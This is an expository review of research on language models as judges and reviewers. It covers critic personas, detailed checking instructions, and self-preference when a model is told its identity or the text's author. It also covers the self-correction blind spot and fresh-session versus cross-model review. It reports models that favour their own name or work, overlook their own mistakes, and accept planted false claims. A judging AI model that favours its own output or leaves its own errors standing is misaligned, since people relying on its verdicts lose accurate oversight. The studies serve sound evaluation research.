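Expert roles also change the style of open-ended answers more than their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, the average score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy changed little, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers with roles also tended to be longer and to use more specialist terms.

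Ji and colleagues tested eight newer models on tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, comparing each request with a version that removed only the role. In seven models, the role increased the depth of expertise, as scored by a language model, and the gain remained after they corrected for length. In one case, adding only the words "as a data scientist" raised the score from 1.0 to 4.2. The gain was more than a change of tone, because the answer with the role covered specific medical risks that the other answer left out.

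The same roles made all eight models worse at following exact instructions, such as using no commas or writing a set number of sentences. The share of prompts on which a model met every requirement fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program rather than a model checked these requirements. In most models, answers with roles also contained slightly more unsupported details, mainly because they were more elaborate. Ji and colleagues examined 321 such cases in one model and found that a third involved statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions.

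If these effects carry over to reviewing, a judge given a critic persona could write objections that look more expert, contain more invented details and follow the scoring rules less closely. This is only a reasonable suspicion, because none of the eight models acted as a judge in this experiment. But it suggests that developers should check a critic's objections and not take their detail as a sign of accuracy.

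### Instructions that name the checks

Telling a judge what to check can help much more than giving it a persona. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tools under two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a report "as if you were a journal referee". The other gave detailed instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general consistency.

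With the short referee-persona prompt, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 34.4% in the machine-learning papers. With the detailed prompt, it found 61.0% and 73.3%. Logs of the astrophysics runs show that it only read each paper and replied when given the short prompt, but also wrote and ran 21 Python scripts when given the detailed one. The share of numerical errors it found rose from 42% to 91%.

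A script gives the judge new evidence about a claim, such as whether a table's percentages add up to 100. This should help the judge tell wrong claims from right ones, and so raise d-prime. The detailed instructions also contributed to the gain. They helped Claude Opus 4.7 even when it reviewed each paper in a single call without tools, by 16.6 points on astrophysics and 28.3 on machine learning.

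The study does not report the figures needed to calculate d-prime. Its false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's objections that are false, whereas calculating d-prime requires the share of sound passages that the reviewer objects to. One share can rise while the other falls. On machine-learning papers without planted errors, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections under the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 under the detailed prompt, 9 of them false. The false share of objections rose from 9% to 13%, although the number of false objections fell.

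With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 also found 81.1% of the planted errors in that field, up from 63.9%, while raising about half as many objections to the clean papers. A reviewer that had only become stricter would have raised more objections to those papers. This is good evidence that instructions can improve what a judge notices as well as how readily it objects. For Claude Code, the detailed prompt lowered the share of objections that were false in both fields.

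The test favours the detailed prompt, because its four kinds of check match the four kinds of planted error. Real papers also have weaknesses that the benchmark leaves out, such as missing controls. In most cases, language models decided whether a reviewer had found an error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. Still, differences of more than 30 points are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

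Detailed instructions work only if the model carries them out. On the astrophysics set, Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system that always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 47%. It also uses models from three developers, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

A role can also carry duties and powers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine agents, all running the same model, build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging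 the others at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

Programs built by teams of agents caught far fewer cases than programs built by one agent. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers that had to approve each part of the work, and told some of them to test the whole system for safety problems. The reviewers ran the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, but in separate conversations, so this comes close to testing a critic's instructions on a model's own output. Neither kind of reviewer reliably closed the gap.

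The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the team's manager write down the safety requirements first. The safety lead had to make sure the finished program met the goal and could change any file to do so. Appointing a lead without written requirements helped on three of the five models but had mixed results on the other two. Before these changes, agents often kept to their own part of the work and left problems elsewhere alone. The role therefore made one agent responsible for the whole program, which a more critical attitude would not do.

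Even this success may be partly a change in strictness. The safety score is the finished program's recall, and treating more patients raises both recall and costs. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the programs mostly differ in where they fall on this trade-off, and that the written requirements made the agents more cautious. The safety goal required more caution, since a missed case of sepsis was fatal. But the higher recall here does not show that the programs got better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

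### Several personas or several models

Some systems use a panel of judges with different personas. In *ChatEval* (2023), an early example, several agents discuss the quality of an answer. The system worked better when the agents had different role prompts than when they shared one. Different roles may direct attention to different parts of an answer, which is useful in open-ended judging.

If the agents all run one model, though, they still share its misconceptions. The benefit of a vote depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the panel's error, where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

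variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If three judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their average score is a third of a single judge's. At ρ = 0.8 it is still 87%, so the two extra judges add little. Personas that share one set of weights could easily have highly correlated errors. In the experiment by Mohtadi and colleagues, most of the larger models gave similar ratings with and without a persona.

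Using different models does not guarantee independent errors either. Laddha and colleagues formed ten panels of three from their five most accurate judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Debate lowered accuracy. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member, while debates between copies of Qwen3-4B and of Phi-4-mini scored about 0.7 points below the single model. These judges again had the answer key, and they had less to discuss when giving a right-or-wrong verdict than judges do on the open-ended questions in *ChatEval*.

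Using different models may be more useful against verdict changes caused by wording. In the safety experiment by Weng and colleagues, rewording a policy changed different models' verdicts on different cases. For any two models, both verdicts changed in less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. A vote among several models could therefore cancel some of these changes.

Changing the model can also matter more than changing the prompt. Under the same one-sentence referee persona, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. None of these experiments compared a panel of personas with a panel of models using the same number of calls and the same voting rule, so an improvement from using several personas could be due to the extra calls rather than the personas.

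## Telling a model who it is or who wrote the text

A critic persona changes how strict a judge is, but developers often also expect it to make the model someone other than the author and to make the text look like someone else's work. Researchers have tested both changes more directly, by giving a model a different name and by changing who appears to have written a text.

### Giving a model another identity

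In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, to see whether models favour the identity that their prompt gives them. Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task adapted from psychology. The prompt contains two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a shuffled list of good words ("love", "peace") and bad words ("war", "hate"). The model writes one of the two names after each word. Its score is the share of words it pairs in its own favour, meaning good words with its own name and bad words with its rival's. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and 1 is the maximum self-preference.

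On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.984 against Gemini. Through the API, the interface that developers' programs use, it scored 0.527, which is not significantly different from neutral. This is probably because the website's system prompt begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT, while the API adds no such line. Without that line, GPT-4o was easily led to misidentify itself. When the team asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

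Lehr and colleagues then added the missing line to the system prompt, sometimes with the model's real name and sometimes with its rival's. They also tried adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The table gives each model's score for its real name against its rival's. Each figure is based on 240 queries.

| Model | Told its real name | Told the rival's name | Real name, told to be unbiased | Rival's name, told to be unbiased |
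|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.002 | 0.835 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.989 | 0.556 | 0.987 | 0.481 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt made GPT-4o assign nearly all the good words to Gemini instead of GPT. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost its preference for its own name but did not switch to GPT. The effect does not depend on what a model has learned about a rival, because GPT-4o also gave almost every good word to "Kingo", an invented model, when told that it was Kingo.

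The team also tested whether any name in the system prompt attracts good words, even if it is not the model's own. They used prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", which mention the name but deny the identity. The preference for GPT was far weaker than with "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name is not enough to explain the effect. GPT-4o scored between 0.418 and 0.504 across three wordings of the denial.

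If identity alone mattered, a model should favour its own name less after being told it is not that model than after being told it is not the rival. Both models did this under two of the three wordings, though one of Gemini's differences was not significant. Under the third wording, both did the opposite. The two wordings that fit the prediction also told the model that it was some other major model, while the third only denied an identity. Mentioning a name may therefore have a small effect of its own, which appears when the prompt offers no other identity.

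Telling the models to be unbiased had little effect. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's score for its real name from 0.943 to 0.835, and it made the model decline the task in 65 of 480 queries, which it had never done before. Gemini's preference for its own name did not change. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-playing, since a model that plays whatever role the prompt requests should also be able to play an unbiased one. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could treat "ChatGPT" as the role and "neutral" as a description of its manner. In one reply printed in the paper, GPT-4o explained its pairings by "general perceived brand persona", which sounds much like role-playing. Both explanations have the same consequence for someone who relies on the verdicts.

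### From word pairs to decisions

Pairing names with words is very different from judging, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the two models to rate a marketing job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot, using four questions with seven-point scales. The candidate's profile praised one AI model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one of two models.

When GPT-4o was told in its prompt that it was ChatGPT, it gave an average score of 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When it was told it was Gemini, the averages were 5.05 and 5.12. The largest difference was for the medical chatbot, where GPT-4o, told it was Gemini, rated the safety of the Gemini version at 5.12 and the GPT version at 4.57.

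In these tests, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. If we draw one rating for each option at random, the linked option's rating is higher about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The team repeated half of the tests but told the models to be unbiased, and this rate fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.

These effects on decisions are real, but most are under a quarter of a point, and none of the tests asked a model to grade its own answers. Every option was also labeled with a model's name, so a preference for a name could affect the choice. If a judge reads an unsigned proof, telling it that it is Gemini may change nothing, because nothing in the proof is linked to either model. A persona such as "you are a highly critical reviewer" differs even more from what was tested because it doesn't name another model, so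 a model could follow it and still treat ChatGPT as its own name.

Newer models may also be harder to rename. Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the identity experiments partly because the four reasoning models they tried nearly always named their own family correctly, even without a system prompt.

### Naming the author

A developer can instead keep the judge's identity the same and change what the prompt says about the author. Chae and colleagues tested this with judges that scored selections of story elements, which contained none of the judges' own writing. The judges first scored the selections without being told who made them. For each of the ten judges, the researchers then formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection"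 and once as the work of "another language model".

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. Who actually wrote the text made no significant difference, and a false label had as much effect as a true one. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under "other". Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised it for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered it for "other".

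A developer could use this effect to make a model judge its own work more harshly, by labelling the work as another model's. Chae and colleagues had no reference verdict for which selections were better, so their experiment can't show whether the harsher judge would also be more accurate. If the label lowers every score by about the same amount, it has the same limits as a strict persona. The label matters more in a comparison, because labelling only one of two answers helps or hurts that answer regardless of its quality.

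In a second test, the same judges scored 90 research proposals on scales from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect. Models rated the security risk of computer code that the prompt attributed to the judge, to another model or to nobody. Each judge's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues describe this as little change, while Chae and colleagues treat 0.43 points out of seven as an important bias, so the two results may be closer than the descriptions suggest. The tasks also differ, and a label probably has more influence on ratings of story elements, whose appeal is a matter of taste, than on ratings of code, where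 a judge can point to security flaws. In Khullar and colleagues' study, where the code appeared in the conversation mattered far more than what the prompt said about its author.

Real names label a text as the judge's own or another model's, and they also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each write ten short blog posts and then vote for the best post on each topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own post 45% of the time when the posts were unsigned, 11% when they carried the right names, and 51% when the names were swapped so that its posts carried Claude's. Claude's name generally raised scores and Gemini's lowered them.

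The study is small, with 30 posts and no significance tests, but it gives reason for caution about the word-pairing results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in both studies, scored 0.867 for its own name against Claude's in the first of Lehr and colleagues' experiments, so a model can pair its name with "wonderful" and still mark down writing signed with that name.

Removing the names prevents all of these effects but leaves the other causes of self-preference in place. In the blog experiment, each model still chose its own unsigned posts between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split among the three authors. Without a reference verdict, we can't tell how much of this preference was justified by the quality of the posts.

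### Moving a claim out of the model's own reasoning

A prompt can also change the apparent author without mentioning one, by placing the text under a different message role. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether this affects which mistakes a model points out. (This team is separate from both of the Chen teams that studied self-preference.) The experiment ran as follows:

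1. Have a model solve a problem, and insert a false step into its written reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96".
2. Let it continue for two turns, and keep only the problems where it did not correct the step.
3. Ask it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result before giving the final answer.
4. In the other conditions, first repeat the false step word for word, as a user message, as the output of a calculator, or as a note from the system's memory.

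A fixed judge model then decided whether each reply explicitly identified the step as wrong. The team tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table covers five of these combinations and shows the percentage of replies that rejected the false step.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by calculator | Repeated in memory |
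|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the repeated versions significantly raised the rate of explicit correction. The best version in each of those ten raised it by 23 to 93 points. Nine of the ten remain significant after adjusting for the large number of comparisons.

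Llama-3.3-70B never named the false step when the step appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 26 of 30 maths problems when the same words also appeared as a memory note. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, rejected the false step in at most five more problems, which is not a significant gain. It already rejected 23 of the 30 false steps without help, so it had little room to improve, and message roles may still affect it.

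The baseline differs from the other conditions in role, but it also leaves out the repeated copy of the step. Repeating one step out of many is a strong hint about where to look. To check whether repetition explained the effect, Chen and colleagues repeated the step inside the model's own reasoning. Rejections rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory note. This is good evidence that repetition alone does not explain the effect, but it comes from one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on one task.

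Further tests on the same model suggest that its rejections depended more on how the text was described than on the message role, although the paper's title refers to role relabelling. Putting the repeated step in plain brackets raised rejections to 33%, and putting it in unlabelled tags raised them to 40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%. Using the word "memory", or a similar one such as "retrieved", raised the rate to between 63% and 70%.

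Warning the model that it might be wrong, which is closer to what a critic persona does, didn't help. When the false step was left in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B pointed it out in 3% of cases after a warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in none after a warning that its arithmetic might be wrong. It pointed out the false step in 23% of cases when told to restate each intermediate result and then verify it.

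### More objections, but no more right answers

The relabelling did not significantly change how often the final answer was right, though with 30 problems the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. With the false step only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still got 77% of the maths problems right, and Llama-3.3-70B got 70%. They did so by working out the correct value again, without mentioning the mistake. With the memory note, the figures were 80% and 57%.

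Whether this matters depends on the task. A critic only outputs objections, so it fails if it silently works around a mistake. In a loop that only needs a correct final answer, the extra objections may not help.

The experiment also repeated only false steps, so it measures recall but not the false-rejection rate. A memory note followed by a request to find mistakes might lead a model to object to true claims as well, in which case part of the 87% would come from strictness rather than from telling true claims from false ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this and that their method needs something else to find the suspicious step first. Tyen and colleagues found with GPT-4 that locating the mistake can be the hard part.

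### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) had already found a similar difference in how models respond to mistakes in their own text and in a user's. In one condition, the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer, including a mistake, and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains the same mistake. In a simple example, when the experimenter had written "1 + 1 is 3" as the model's answer, the model stopped without correcting it, but when the user's message contained the same claim, the model replied that the answer is 2.

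Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the mistakes in the user's message and 20% of those in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Each model was given the same mistakes in both conditions, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

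But the two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. When the mistake is in its own answer, the model is partway through a reply and nobody has asked it to check anything. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model is starting a new reply, and it is natural to correct someone else's false statement. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these effects and limits the claim to the roles in a conversation. A judge that is given a finished answer and asked to find mistakes is in a better position to catch them than a model in the middle of a sentence.

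The remedies also suggest that the models were able to correct their mistakes but did not use that ability. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered in 12% of cases without the word and 87% with it, slightly more than with reasoning on. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer noticing a mistake. Reasoning models, whose training examples are full of corrections, had a small blind spot or none, which fits gpt-oss-20B's high baseline in the later experiment.

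In two small models, Tsui also built a steering vector from the difference in activations between the two conditions. Moving the activations away from the "own mistake" side made the models correct more of their own mistakes, even though the prompt stayed the same. This is stronger causal evidence than comparing prompts alone. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

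### What a label cannot supply

These mistakes were mostly planted, and the models had the knowledge to correct many of them. A model's real mistakes are a harder test. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections may have come from a second look rather than from the change of author.

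About nine in ten errors remained uncorrected. The models may have known enough to correct some of them with a better prompt, but we would expect roughly this result if most uncorrected errors reflect what a model believes. A label can change which text a model challenges, and so lead it to raise an objection it could already make, but the label adds no knowledge.

The same distinction applies to a critic persona. Telling a model "You are reviewing another model's work" may make it report more slips, especially if it has had no reasoning training. The reviewer still has the same gaps as before, but a developer who sees the extra objections could easily conclude that it has become independent of the author.

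### Deferring to the apparent author

Presenting a model's answer as someone else's can also make the judge accept it too readily. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which most instruction-tuned models gave more weight to a user's statement than to an assistant's statement about the same thing. Models also tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. A judge that scores its own essay too high might score it even higher if it seems to be the user's.

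Chen and colleagues tested for this risk using problems that the models had already solved correctly. They inserted a false claim and counted how often the final answer adopted it. The models adopted the claim at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared under an outside role. Qwen2.5-72B adopted it about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning. By default, these models were far more easily misled by text that appeared to be their own.

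That resistance depended on the instructions. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory note as true and not to verify it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%. The claims were also bare statements about arithmetic and simple logic, which a model can check by working them out. It may not be able to check a claim about a user's experience or the quality of a user's poem this way, so the apparent author could matter more in those cases.

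No experiment here compared a model's grades for its own answers when labeled as the user's with its grades for the same answers unsigned, checking both against a reference verdict. Without that comparison, attributing the answer to the user means guessing which bias is larger. Leaving the author out and asking for specific checks avoids both labels. If the review takes place in the same conversation, the model can still see its earlier reasoning, and removing that reasoning is a larger change than changing any label.

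## Self-review compared with a fresh session and with another model

A judge in a fresh session doesn't have the generator's reasoning in its context, and a judge that is a different model also has different weights. Experimenters measure how much each change helps by giving the same work to several reviewers and comparing the results.

### One set of texts, ten kinds of review

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. (This is not the Song of *Mind the Gap*.) Each text contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, making 150 in total. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on each text, for a total of 900 sessions.

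A program compared the reviewers' objections with the list of planted errors. In this study, recall is the share of planted errors that a review finds, and *precision* is the share of its objections that match a planted error. The *F1 score* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a review raises four objections and two of them match two of the five planted errors, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer that objects to everything gets high recall but low precision, so its F1 stays low.

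The table gives average scores in percent. Song calculated F1 for each session before averaging, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Reviewer | Session | Sees the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same | yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | same | yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fresh | no | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
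| Claude Opus 4.6 | fresh | yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | no | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | no | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | no | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

All the scores are low, partly because the program counted any objection that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it pointed out a real flaw of Claude's own.

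Fresh-session review scored 1.5 points higher than same-session review, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). When the fresh-session reviewer also saw the original request, as a same-session reviewer does, it scored 3.3 points lower than same-session review. These results don't clearly show that a new session helps by itself.

Only the second pass in the same conversation scored significantly below fresh-session review. The comparison may be unfair, because the prompt for the second pass instructed the model to focus on parts it had not criticised before. Errors that the first pass had already found could therefore count as missed.

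### The earlier claim for fresh sessions

These results weaken the main claim of an earlier paper. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) reported, from the same Claude sessions, that fresh-session review beat every alternative. That claim rested on the first of three runs, in which fresh-session review scored 37.2% and same-session review scored 25.7%. In the second run, same-session review scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%.

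Song later excluded the third same-session run. The script that wrote its result files already contained 92% of the run's error descriptions word for word, so they may not be genuine model output. The fresh-session advantage is statistically significant in the March paper's test only if that run is included. The corrected paper keeps only the claim that a fresh session beats a second pass in the same session.

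The study may also underrate fresh sessions. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean. The matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct objections in English.

Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a new context when models rated software patches they had written themselves. The *AUROC*, the probability that a judge rates a working patch higher than a faulty one, was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same reply.

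The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of errors. The patches that Khullar and colleagues used contained the model's own mistakes, so the conversation could lead the model to defend them. Song's errors were added to the texts after Claude had written them, so the conversation contained no justification for them and may even have contained the correct original. A fresh session probably helps most when it removes a bad justification.

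### What a second model adds

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any reviewer, but not significantly higher than fresh-session Claude's. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Gemini raised few objections, and a larger share of them were correct than any other reviewer's, but it missed at least three-quarters of the planted errors. Switching between outside models changed the score by up to 8.3 points, much more than switching from the same session to a fresh one did.

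A second model may be more useful as an addition than as a replacement. In the first run, fresh-session Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006 after correction). Across all combinations of runs, the worst Claude and GPT-5.4 pair found 44.7% of the errors, more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

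But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, so Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, using the 29 texts without failed sessions. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different model.

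The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their success rates of 37.3% and 42.7% had been independent, together they would have found 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 64% of the errors, or 96 instead of the 85 they found. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, which limits how much another review can add. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

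### Code and documents

Fresh-session Claude was the best reviewer of code, with an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it saw the request and 29.8% when it didn't. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it, compared with 24.5% for Claude. Every review of the tutorials by an outside model scored higher than every review by Claude.

Song suggests that Claude reviews code with the same understanding of programming patterns it used to write it, while another model brings different expectations to a document. The evidence for the claim about code is weak. GPT-5.4, when given the request, found slightly more of the planted errors in code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%). Claude scored higher because a larger share of its objections matched the list of planted errors, and some of GPT-5.4's other objections may have been about real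 flaws. Each category contains only ten texts, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

An outside reviewer can also object to something only because it doesn't know about it. Song used keywords to classify the 1,995 false objections by outside models and attributed 187 to the reviewer's training. Most of these claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, presumably because the reviewer had never learned of it. Nobody checked the classification by hand.

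Several other features of the study call for caution. Song is its only author. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so they can't be verified. Each outside model differs from Claude in both ability and origin, and the design can't separate their effects. Song also ran the pair comparison on public data from an older benchmark, where the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2).

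The choice of errors may matter most. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors itself and recorded the right answer for each, so it had the information to recognise them, at least when it planted them. Another model should help most with mistakes that the generator lacks the information to recognise, and few or none of the 150 errors in this experiment are of that kind.

### A self-reviewer that was too harsh

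Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested reviewers on a model's real mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, solved 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without an answer key:

- Flash-Lite itself, in a separate call that showed it only the problem and the end of the solution, so this was a fresh-session review
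- gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI
- Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems

When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the objections and revised its solution once.

| | Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
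| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The self-reviewer caught 85% of the errors, the most of any reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. gpt-oss-20b caught 56% of the errors and rejected 2% of the correct answers. D-prime measures how well a reviewer tells errors from correct answers, separately from how strict it is. It is z(0.854) − z(0.346) = 1.05 + 0.40, or about 1.45, for the self-reviewer and z(0.563) − z(0.019) = 0.16 + 2.07, or about 2.2, for gpt-oss-20b.

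The outside reviewer was therefore less strict and apparently better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If suspicion follows the normal distributions that d-prime assumes, Flash-Lite would catch about 27% of the errors if it were lenient enough to reject only 2% of correct answers, as gpt-oss-20b did. That is half as many errors as gpt-oss-20b caught. The d-prime estimate for gpt-oss-20b is imprecise because it depends on a single false rejection. With three, it would be about 1.7.

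Flash-Lite judged its own answers too harshly, although the usual worry is that a model will be too lenient with its own work. If a critic persona had made it stricter, it would have rejected even more correct answers. The 18 false rejections did little damage only because Flash-Lite returned the same correct answer in 15 of them. In the other 3, it changed the correct answer to a wrong one. If all 18 answers had become wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% without any review.

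Accuracy rose significantly with the outside reviewer, from 52% to 64% (p = 0.0005). With self-review it rose to 58%, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.146). But the two final accuracies do not differ significantly (p = 0.238). The study provides good evidence that the two reviewers rejected different answers, but only weak evidence that one led to better results.

Tanveer's results also can't show that gpt-oss-20b did better because it was a different model. It may simply have been better at maths, since Tanveer did not measure how many of the 100 problems it could solve alone. Its reviews and the resulting revisions also used almost twice as many extra tokens as self-review did, which could explain the difference too. A rate limit cut off 16% of its reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which lowers its recall and may hide a few false rejections.

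Using a reviewer model from another developer does not guarantee a useful review. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything, and none of the 100 final answers changed, although the review doubled the number of tokens. In one case, it praised a wrong solution in fluent mathematical language. Its behaviour also depended on the prompt, since a longer version had mostly produced empty replies.

### A different reviewer or a better one

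To help separate these explanations, Xiang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
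|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 82.8 | 91.4 |

Review by the other model was the best choice for GPT-5.5's programs but the worst for Claude's. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own and broke 6. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 working ones, while Claude fixed 3 of its own and broke 3.

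The stronger programmer was the better reviewer in both rows, as we would expect if ability mattered more than independence. Of GPT-5.5's programs, 83 worked without review, 98 after its own review and 104 after Claude's, so most of the benefit came from having any second attempt. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's programs did slightly worse than those Claude wrote alone.

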